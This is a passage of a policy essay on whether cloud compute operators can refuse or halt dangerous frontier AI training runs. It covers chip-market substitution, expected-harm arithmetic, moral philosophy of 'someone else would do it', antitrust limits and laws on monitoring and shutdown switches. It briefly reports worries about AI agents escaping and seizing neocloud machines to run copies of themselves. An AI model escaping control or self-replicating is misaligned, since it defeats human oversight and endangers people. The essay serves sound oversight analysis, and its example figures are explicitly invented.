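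No operator is publicly known to have halted a frontier lab's training run because it was dangerous. The known halts were by the labs themselves, such as OpenAI's pause in September and its earlier two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, announced in August. An operator could have interrupted a run for a day or two without outsiders knowing, since neither the operator nor the lab would have to announce it. A permanent cut-off would be much harder to hide, because CoreWeave and SpaceX report to shareholders on how much they depend on their largest customers.

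## Whether another operator would take the customer

When an operator turns a lab away or cuts it off, it prevents a dangerous training run only if the lab can't get the computing elsewhere. Its chances of doing so depend a great deal on timing. Before signing a contract, the lab may have a year to find another operator. If it loses a cluster halfway through a run, it needs a similar one within days or weeks. If every operator refuses together, the lab has only its own machines and whatever computing it can find outside the group.

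### Before the lab signs a contract

The number of operators is a poor guide to how easily a customer could replace one. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of operators by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks 323 companies but awards a medal to only 19 neoclouds. Even a medal doesn't show that a company could host a frontier run, because the ratings cover clusters that the operator manages for its customers, while the largest labs usually rent bare metal and manage it themselves.

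Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, of which at least $389.9 billion, or 82%, will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. If one of the four turned Anthropic away, the obvious places to ask would be the other three and a few companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave.

Those companies would also need spare chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, labs typically reserve clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more, roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (GPUs), for four or five years at a time. In the spring of 2026, customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked operators for just 64 older chips, half had none left. In September, Nanos and colleagues wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero." A lab that lost an order then could have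 found plenty of willing operators but no chips to rent until someone finished another data center.

The rental market for AI chips loosened in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. An index of actual rental deals had fallen between 9% and 24% from its autumn peaks, depending on the chip. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

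Falling GPU prices may not have helped labs looking for a frontier training cluster. Elon Musk said on November 28 that prices were falling for customers who needed about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk sells these clusters, so he has an interest in saying their prices are rising. The pattern is still plausible, because many companies can put together 5,000 chips but very few can connect 100,000 on one fast network.

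A lab may also be able to use an operator's machines without becoming its customer. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers commonly rent clusters from neoclouds and resell the computing to labs, and that some customers sublet part of what they rent. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that subletting has become more common. So a neocloud could refuse a lab and still end up hosting it under a contract with a hyperscaler. To prevent this, the neocloud would have to make resellers disclose who the final user is.

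### In the middle of a run

A lab that loses its cluster during a run has a harder problem, because it needs enough idle chips of the right kind on one network almost immediately. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that Anthropic had done nearly all of its pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, on Google's own chips, called TPUs. 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* also reports Patel's view that engineers shape a model to suit particular chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, designed its models around Nvidia's chips, and they run poorly on TPUs. If Google stopped an Anthropic run, an idle Nvidia cluster might therefore be a poor substitute, even though Anthropic has software for both. The evidence is indirect, because moving a half-trained model is a different task from running a finished one.

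Google is no longer the only company with TPUs. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists OpenAI, Meta and Oracle among TPU customers. But these companies have their own uses for the chips and would have to give some up to host another lab. A lab also can't easily assemble a large cluster from leftover chips at several sites. Constantin reported that SpaceX had trouble doing this with its own data centers.

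The best replacement is probably a cluster that the lab already rents from someone else. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run on 100,000 would have needed about 8% of them. If one of its other clusters was suitable, Anthropic could have moved users' questions and smaller experiments off it, copied the checkpoint over and resumed the run, losing some sales or experiments. That cluster's operator would not have had to agree to take the run, and might not have noticed the change.

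A lab with a single operator can't do any of this. During a shortage, it might have to wait months for another cluster. The largest labs are therefore the hardest to stop this way, and they are also the most likely to be training the most capable models.

Losing a whole operator would hurt even a large lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic got $5.0 billion of computing through short-term contracts, about half of what it spent on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX's largest customer paid SpaceX almost exactly the same amount. Anthropic also has $213.8 billion of commitments that either can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting a loan. It expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could and left in the spring,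 Anthropic could be short of computing for months. But Anthropic would still decide which work to give up, and its main training run would probably be among the last to go.

### Who gets the machines next

Operators can also replace labs. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity because of "the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", in a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. The same shortage made it hard for Anthropic to replace SpaceX.

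This claim is now being tested on a small scale. Parekh reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older Nvidia chips, and that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price. "Easily" may be slightly too strong for older chips in a softer market, but at that discount someone will probably lease them.

The most likely new tenant for a frontier cluster is another frontier lab. In November, Musk said that SpaceX would be happy to take Anthropic's capacity back, and 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026) notes that SpaceX could use it for Grok or offer it to other customers. One of these might be Google, which has already agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If Google also took over Anthropic's share, it could move some of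 its own work to SpaceX's machines and rent Anthropic the machines this freed. Anthropic would then lose little computing power from SpaceX's refusal.

An operator that refuses a lab on safety grounds has to consider which lab will rent the computing capacity instead. If the first lab tests its models carefully and the second doesn't, the refusal could increase the danger. But the operator also chooses its next tenant, so it can't excuse the second lab's recklessness as a side effect of refusing the first. It could ask the second lab the same questions and refuse it for the same reasons.

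### How much difference a refusal makes

Let r be the chance that the lab finds a replacement, H the expected harm avoided if the run never happens, and D the harm avoided if the run is only delayed. The expected benefit of refusing is

(1 − r) × H + r × D.

The first part covers cases where the lab gives up, and the second covers cases where it continues later. A delay can do some good because the lab might finish a safety test it would otherwise have skipped, or other companies might fix software the model could have attacked.

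The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people, so H is 100 expected deaths. In a slack market, the lab is almost sure to find another cluster quickly, so r might be 95% and D only 2. In a scarce market, r might be 50%, and a longer delay might raise D to 15. The last step is to subtract any extra harm the next tenant does with the machines. In a slack market, a rival could have rented similar machines anyway, so the refusal hardly changes what the rival does. In a scarce market, the refusal may give the rival a cluster it couldn't otherwise have had.

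| Expected deaths | Slack market | Scarce market |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided because the run never happens, (1 − r) × H | 5 | 50 |
| Avoided because of the delay, r × D | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Total avoided | 6.9 | 57.5 |
| Extra deaths from the rival's use | 1 | 40 |
| Net benefit of refusing | 5.9 | 17.5 |

Scarcity makes the refusal more than eight times as effective at preventing harm from the first lab, but only about three times as good overall. In the scarce market, refusing does good only if the rival's use of the cluster adds fewer than 57.5 expected deaths. If the rival were as dangerous as the first lab and had no other way to get a cluster, its use would add 100 expected deaths, and refusing would lead to a net increase of 42.5.

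The benefit in the slack market is small by comparison, but an operator that could save about six lives by turning down a customer would need a good reason not to. The operator might lose a lot of money, since a slack market also makes it harder to find another customer.

The chance of replacement depends on how many other operators have room and how willing they are. If there are n of them, and each would independently accept the lab with probability p, then

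r = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each other operator has a 50% chance of taking the customer, the chance that at least one will is 50% with one such operator and about 94% with four. This calculation assumes that operators decide independently, but they read the same news and face similar pressures. If the same evidence would deter all of them, the calculation overstates the chance that at least one would take the customer.

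An operator that publishes its reasons for refusing a customer can lower p, the chance that each other operator would accept. If four others have room and p falls from 50% to 20%, then r, the chance that at least one accepts, falls from 94% to 59%. With H at 100 and D at 2, the benefit of refusing rises from about 8 expected deaths averted to about 42, before subtracting the rival's share. An operator that refuses quietly, to avoid embarrassing a former customer, may give up most of the good it could have done.

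D can also be negative, because a dangerous run may become more dangerous if a careful operator's refusal sends it to a careless operator. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in September that "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity", in a post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce. He worried that escaped AI agents would take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. With D at −10, refusing in the slack market would cause 4.5 more expected deaths than it prevented, even before counting the rival.

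### "If we refuse, someone else will"

A manager who wants to keep a dangerous customer is unlikely to calculate any of this. She will say that if her company refuses, someone else will take the business. Spelled out, her argument is:

1. If we refuse, another operator will host the run.
2. The run will then do the same harm.
3. So refusing would make no difference to the harm.
4. Supplying a run is wrong only if refusing would make a difference.
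5. So supplying this run is not wrong.

The first premise is often likely but seldom certain, and under the formula even a small chance of stopping a run can matter when the harm is large. Operators also help make the premise true by believing it. If five operators each accept dangerous customers because they expect the other four to, each is right about the others, and the customer is certain to get its cluster. The second premise ignores the delay and any difference in how carefully the two operators watch their customers.

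Even if both were true, premise 4 would look doubtful. A hired killer might know that his client has a second killer waiting in case he declines, but hardly anyone would think this excuses him. Philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to say exactly why.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health, with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George declines, the post will go to another chemist who doesn't share his scruples and would probably advance the research faster. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would have to tell George to accept. He objected that this treats George as a mere channel for good and bad results and ignores the special responsibility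 people have for what they themselves do.

A company may not have deep convictions as George does, though the engineers who would maintain the cluster might. The utilitarian case for taking the job is also weaker for an operator. George could do his research slowly, but an operator has promised the lab machines that run at full speed, so it can't quietly help less than its replacement would. It can, however, set conditions that the replacement wouldn't, such as outside testing and the right to cut off a run after an escape. If the lab accepts them, keeping the customer may be better than refusing it, but only if the operator is willing to use its rights and halt a run.

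Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. The same reasoning applies when a lab divides a training run among many operators, and none of them is excused because it supplies only a few of the chips.

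The bean example doesn't settle what to do when someone else would step in. Glover thought the argument that someone else would do it anyway sometimes works, but that people who rely on it tend to forget side effects, including how their choice influences others. He was wary of refusing just to avoid personal involvement in a wrong, because he thought this placed too much value on one's own virtue.

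In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference to the outcome.

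Something similar happens when a lab rents a suitable cluster from each of two operators and could move its run from one to the other. Neither operator could prevent the run by withdrawing alone, but if both know of the danger and keep supplying the lab, Parfit's conclusion seems to apply to both. It applies less clearly to a second operator that is only willing to step in, since that operator hasn't done anything yet. But the first operator is still supplying the run, and the hired killer's case suggests that another operator's willingness to do the same doesn't excuse the first.

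Parfit defined the responsible group as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. The lab alone could have prevented it by not training the model, so the definition, read literally, leaves out every operator. It would also leave out the driver of a getaway car. The definition may work well for equals like the two shooters, but it doesn't cover a supplier's obligations when somebody else is the main wrongdoer.

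Shelly Kagan gave a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He kept premise 4 and disputed the claim of no difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers it and causes the deaths of 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know his place in the count should therefore expect to cause one death on average.

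An operator can be in a similar position. Imagine a lab that wants to divide a run among five operators and needs any four of them. One operator's refusal stops the run only if exactly one of the other four also refuses. If each of these four has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the probability is

4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3 ≈ 29%.

With H at 100, refusing would prevent about 29 expected deaths, although it would usually change nothing. If each of the others has only a 1% chance of refusing, the figure falls to about 4. If the operator knows that all four have signed and won't withdraw, it falls to zero.

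Mark Budolfson has made the related objection that real supply chains have waste and spare stock, so the chance that one purchase changes anything may be much smaller than Kagan's one in 25. A lab with spare clusters has the same kind of buffer. Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some collective harms have no trigger, because no single contribution makes a difference that matters to anyone. This seems less of a problem for computing, because a run with a tenth fewer chips will usually take longer, even if no particular chip decides whether it finishes.

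Nefsky later proposed, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference. The act can help if, when the person does it, the outcome might still not happen, partly because too few people act that way. A refusal meets this condition while other operators are still deciding, since the run might go ahead because too few of them refused. Once all the others have firmly committed themselves, one more refusal can't help to stop the run.

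Williams and Parfit still give an operator in that last position a reason to refuse, though the results of refusing do not. The reason seems strong when the operator has specific knowledge, such as a lab's own test results showing that it is about to build something that could kill many people, and much weaker when the operator has only a general worry about frontier AI. A manager who says that someone else will take the customer is seldom in that last position, because she normally says it before she has asked anyone, when her own refusal could still affect what the others do.

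### When every operator refuses

If all the operators refused together, r would fall sharply. With r at 5% and the other scarce-market figures unchanged, refusing would prevent almost 96 expected deaths instead of 57.5.

The effect on rivals depends on what the operators refuse. If they refuse a particular lab, its rivals get the machines. If they refuse any run above a certain size unless the lab has done certain tests, the rivals have to do the tests too, and much of the extra harm disappears.

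Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX could ignore the refusal because they have their own data centers, so OpenAI and Anthropic would bear most of the burden. Operators abroad might also stay out of the agreement, though they had very little to offer a few years ago. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examined 187 cloud regions, the areas in which six large American and Chinese operators group their data centers, in October 2023. Only 9 offered H100s, then the best chips for training, and 8 of these were in the United States. The survey left out neoclouds and private clusters, and companies have built a great deal since, so a determined lab would probably have more choice now.

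A joint refusal is also hard to sustain. The more operators refuse, the more the lab will pay the one that gives in. Some managers might be willing to refuse if their competitors promised to do the same, but others would break such a promise for $3 billion a month.

The promise could also be illegal. American competition law generally lets a company choose its own customers, but the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to refuse the same customer, known as a group boycott, can be one of these. Good intentions are a poor defense. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and held that the boycott would not be justified even if the copying was illegal. *National Society of Professional Engineers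 v. United States* (1978) is even closer to the operators' position. The engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

Not every joint refusal is automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should usually examine a refusal more closely before ruling it illegal, unless the companies have market power or control something their competitors need. A group of operators large enough to stop a frontier run might well have both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would look especially suspicious if they agreed to cut off OpenAI, since all three sell their own AI models and own shares in Anthropic.

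Operators have safer ways to reach a similar result. Each could independently set and publish its requirements for customers with very large clusters. An outside body could write a common standard, with tests that any lab could pass and a way to appeal, and let each operator decide whether to adopt it. Such a standard would not remove the legal risk, especially if the operators controlled the body, but it would look much less like a plan to exclude a competitor. Operators may also jointly ask the government for a law that binds all of them.

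An operator that learns a particular run is dangerous can refuse the customer and publish its evidence, as far as its duty of confidentiality allows. Competitors who read the evidence and separately decide to refuse have not made an agreement merely because they reached the same decision. If their executives discuss the customer by phone first, a court could infer an agreement.

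## Rules that would require operators to watch and to stop runs

A law could make every operator refuse the same dangerous run, which operators can't safely agree among themselves to do. It would also weaken the excuse that a competitor will take the run, because the competitor would be breaking the law. Some competitors might break it anyway, and others would be in countries where it doesn't apply, but a refused lab would have fewer operators to turn to.

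A law would also help an operator that had to break its contract to stop a run, because courts generally excuse a company from a promise that a government order prevents it from keeping.

As of December 2026, no American or EU law appears to require operators to look for dangerous training runs or stop them. Lawmakers have come fairly close to requiring this. An American rule that took effect in November already makes some operators turn customers away, but for a different reason.

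### Identify, report, verify, stop

Proposals for such a law would require operators to do up to four things: identify their customers, report large runs to the government, verify what customers tell them, and stop runs that break the rules.

The first proposed rule is borrowed from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to find out who is opening an account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same for cloud operators. At the time, American operators had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Under the scheme, an operator would convert each customer's chip-hours into a total number of operations and apply the checks only to customers above a threshold. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved. For customers above it, the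 operator would gather information about them, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a profile the government considered high-risk to the Commerce Department. The government could then require the operator to deny them service.

Egan and Heim wanted operators to work together to catch customers who split a run to stay below the threshold, and asked the government to publish guidance on how operators could share information without breaking competition law. They also pointed out that an AI agent could try to rent machines to run copies of itself, and that an identity check might catch it. This possibility seemed remote in 2023, but less so after the escapes of 2026.

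Heim and colleagues expanded the idea in 2024 into four roles for operators.

- As "securers", operators would protect models and data from theft.
- As "record keepers", they would store basic information about who used how much computing, so that investigators could trace a model to its maker after an incident.
- As "verifiers", they would check customers' identities and claims, such as whether a lab had reported a run that the law required it to report.
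- As "enforcers", they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

Reporting is a separate matter in this scheme, because an operator could keep records without sending them to anyone until a law required it.

Enforcement could be very easy or very hard for an operator. In one of the paper's examples, the operator denies computing to a lab without the necessary license, which only requires checking a document. In another, the operator disables an AI system that is behaving like a computer worm, so it has to recognize the behavior and decide how serious it is. The license check depends on somebody else having examined the lab first, and the United States does not license frontier labs.

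### The reporting rule for foreign customers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, was the first serious American attempt to give operators such duties. It required labs to report their largest runs, and anyone with a very large cluster to report its location and computing power. It also directed the Commerce Department to make operators report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

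The Commerce Department published a proposed rule on January 29, 2024. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, an operator's report would have had to include the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Operators would also have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers, and the Commerce Secretary could have restricted or prohibited accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

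The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so operators would not have had to report on OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers with frontier-sized workloads.

The other difficulty was deciding which models counted. The rule applied to models with "capabilities that could be used to aid or automate" malicious cyber activity, and its examples included generating misinformation. Lu objects that the rule did not explain how anyone would determine a model's capabilities. An operator can't determine them from telemetry, so it would have had to report every large foreign run or start examining customers' code and data.

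President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The proposed rule was also based on an order from his first administration about foreign hackers using American cloud services, and the revocation did not affect that order. In the fall of 2025 Lu still described the rule as a draft, and Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

### California's shutdown clause

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer than any other American bill to requiring operators to stop runs. In its final form, it applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It put most of its duties on labs, but one section covered companies that operate computing clusters.

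The bill defined a computing cluster as machines on a very fast network with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each, or half as many if one counts their faster speed with 8-bit numbers. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- learn who the customer was and what it wanted the cluster for;
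- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty required operators only to have the switch. The section on clusters did not specify when to use it, so an operator with a working switch would have complied even if it watched a reckless run continue to the end. The switch also had to be able to shut down everything, including inference for the lab's users, although pausing one cluster might often be enough.

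Even so, a duty to have a shutdown switch would have been useful. At a site split among several companies, such as Lake Mariner, someone would have had to decide in advance which company could turn the machines off. Operators would also have had a strong reason to demand shutdown rights in their contracts with labs. Labs could not have avoided those rights by going to a competitor subject to the same law.

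Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he mainly criticized the bill for using size and cost to decide which models to regulate, and argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law a year later without any duties for operators.

### The export rule of November 2026

Until very recently, American export law did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. The Bureau reaffirmed the position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a country such as Malaysia. In May 2025 the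 Bureau warned that a company could need a license if it knew that the model being trained was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial training remained largely free of controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on November 19. Under the new rule, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries, but under the rule's text they depend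 on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered.

The rule applies directly to operators. Even one that already has its chips must get a license before it starts supplying such a customer above the limit. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

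Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 16,000. The limit is then

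12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch. It also requires nothing of an operator that rents 100,000 chips to a careless American lab, because the license depends on the customer's nationality rather than the danger of the run.

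The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. When senators introduced the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that the Bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The Bureau has tried to avoid this problem by controlling the chips according to how the data center will use them, instead of controlling the rental itself.

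The Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, would give the Bureau clear authority over remote access. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Bureau could extend controls to remote use that posed "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't specify which countries or chips the controls would cover, so operators would have no new duties until the Bureau wrote further rules. The research institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

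The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports adding a group of chip bills to the year-end defense package. It does not name the Remote Access Security Act among them.

### The laws that bind only labs

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the company that provides the model. If the model poses systemic risk, that company must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The security duty may affect cloud operators indirectly, because a lab that rents its machines would need security terms in its contract with the operator.

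California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also bind labs. An operator such as Google has duties under these laws because it trains frontier models itself, but the laws do not require it to check what Anthropic is training on its machines. A lab that lost control of a model would have to inform the state, but the laws do not appear to require labs to tell their operators about safety incidents.

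| Measure | Whom it binds | What it demands of operators | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Labs and operators | Report very large clusters, and foreign customers' large runs | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule of January 2024 | Operators | Identify foreign customers and report their large runs | Apparently never finalized |
| California's SB 1047 | Labs and operators | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed September 2024 |
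| Export rule on remote access | Chip sellers and overseas operators | Check who owns customers; get a license to serve some of them | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comments until January 19, 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until the Bureau writes rules | Depends on those rules | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |
| EU AI Act | Labs | Nothing directly | In force; the Commission has been able to fine labs since August 2026 |
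| California's SB 53 | Labs | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Labs | Nothing | Take effect in January 2027 |

### If customers move abroad

The most common objection to strict rules for operators is that customers will leave for countries without them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers partly for this reason. They expected American operators to lose business while China built its own computing capacity or found access elsewhere. Heim and colleagues say their own scheme would need to be international to work.

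The November rule shows how one country can regulate operators in other countries. It applies to American-controlled chips wherever they go, even inside a server that someone else has built. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales against countries that tolerate evasion. The same method could in principle be used to impose safety conditions. Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, that the United States let companies use its best chips only if they agree to minimum standards.

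The method is weak against a run in progress. A foreign operator that continues without a license faces "future export restrictions", so it may lose its next shipment but keep the chips it has. To stop a run within hours, the US government would need the cooperation of the operator or of the government of the country where the cluster is located. The threat of losing future shipments would also do little to deter an operator that uses Chinese chips.

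Moving is also slow for a frontier lab, because a very large data center takes almost two years to build. A strict American law would work best against runs already in progress and against labs with no suitable cluster overseas. Over five or ten years, it might push new data centers to other countries, unless those countries adopted similar rules.

### Confidentiality and cost

Labs don't want operators to learn how they train their models, particularly when the operator is a competitor like Google. The first two demands would reveal little to operators, because they already have the information required. Reporting it to a regulator would spread it further, though, and a government list of every large training run would interest spies and rival labs. Collecting only a few facts about a few very large runs would limit the damage from a leak.

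A French lab or ministry might also not want its American operator reporting to Washington. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell abroad, especially to governments, and suggest that the industry develop common standards that protect privacy. The objection was particularly strong against the 2024 proposal, which singled out foreigners. A rule that treated foreign and American labs alike would be easier to defend and would cover more of the runs that matter.

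Verifying and stopping runs are harder to reconcile with confidentiality. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing. An operator required to inspect a run would have to give up that protection, unless the lab agreed to prove something about the run.

The cost of compliance depends mainly on the threshold. The law firm article *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the Act could significantly disrupt operators' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has been based on the assumption that cloud computing is not an export. The November rule already creates some of this work. Morrison Foerster, for example, advises operators with several linked sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

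A rule for frontier runs would apply to far fewer customers. An operator might have only two or three customers with clusters of 100,000 chips, and the cost of identifying them and keeping their records would be tiny compared with the rent. Mistaken halts would cost much more, since a day's use of 100,000 chips costs about $12 million at the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX. A law that required halts would need to state who can order one and on what evidence, how quickly the lab can appeal, and who pays if the order was wrong. SB 1047 avoided these questions for operators by requiring only that they be able to carry out a shutdown.

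### Searching on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, and that company can give the police what it finds. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. The search then has to meet the same standard as a police search, which often requires a warrant.

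The closest precedents Lu discusses involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they discover them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with known images, because no law required it to. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for its searches.

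Lu thinks Commerce's 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because it required operators to report runs they knew about and did not require them to search for any. A broader rule would be more likely to fail. Operators measure chips and networks to run their business, but there is no public sign that they examine what customers' models are learning. If they started only because a law required it, they could hardly claim an independent purpose. Their acceptable use policies would help somewhat, since operators have their own interest in enforcing them.

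If an operator's software flags a run as suspicious and the operator sends the customer's files to the government before any employee has looked at them, officials may need a warrant to open them. Federal appeals courts disagree on this. Two have held that opening the flagged files goes beyond the company's own search, and two have held that it does not. It would be legally safer for an operator to have an employee review the files first, for the operator's own reasons.

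Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of information. People usually have little protection for business records that they have knowingly given to another company. Lu expects this to apply to chip-hours and payment details but not to encrypted data, which the customer has taken steps to hide. Courts have not settled how to treat encrypted data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create a right to privacy. Lu's conclusion about chip-hours and payment details has much stronger legal support. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. A rule that required operators to provide only customers' names and the size of their runs would closely resemble that law.

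Lu also argues that a law forcing operators to write software for decrypting customers' data might be compelled speech under the First Amendment, because courts have sometimes treated code as speech. This argument seems less certain, because a court could view a decryption tool as machinery that expresses nothing.

The constitutional problem is also more serious for prosecutions than for halts. The abuse-image cases arose because defendants wanted courts to exclude the evidence against them, but an operator doesn't need admissible evidence to halt a run. However, a lab could ask a court to block the monitoring rule itself. American labs would have a stronger claim than foreign ones, since courts give foreigners abroad much weaker Fourth Amendment protection, so extending the 2024 proposal to domestic customers would have made a challenge more likely.

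A rule that only required operators to report what they already knew would be fairly safe in court, but it would give them a reason not to find out more. Lawmakers could instead require labs to do the testing. An outside auditor would certify that a planned run met the safety requirements. Operators could not host a run above a certain size without a certificate, and they would have to stop the run if the auditor withdrew the certificate. An operator would need to know only the customer, the size of the run and whether the certificate was valid, so it would not have to search anyone's code or data. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest labs from 2028. That could be a starting point, though auditing a company once a year is different from checking a particular run.

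## Whether knowledge and power make operators the most responsible suppliers

No law yet requires an operator to stop a dangerous run, so its responsibility is mostly moral. The case for singling out operators depends on how they compare with upstream firms such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. The table compares them for a run that is already under way.

| Supplier | What it knows of the run | Power to stop it | Speed | How easily the lab could replace it |
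|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography maker (ASML) | Little beyond what is in the news | None; it can only refuse to sell machines for future chips | Years | Nobody else sells the machines |
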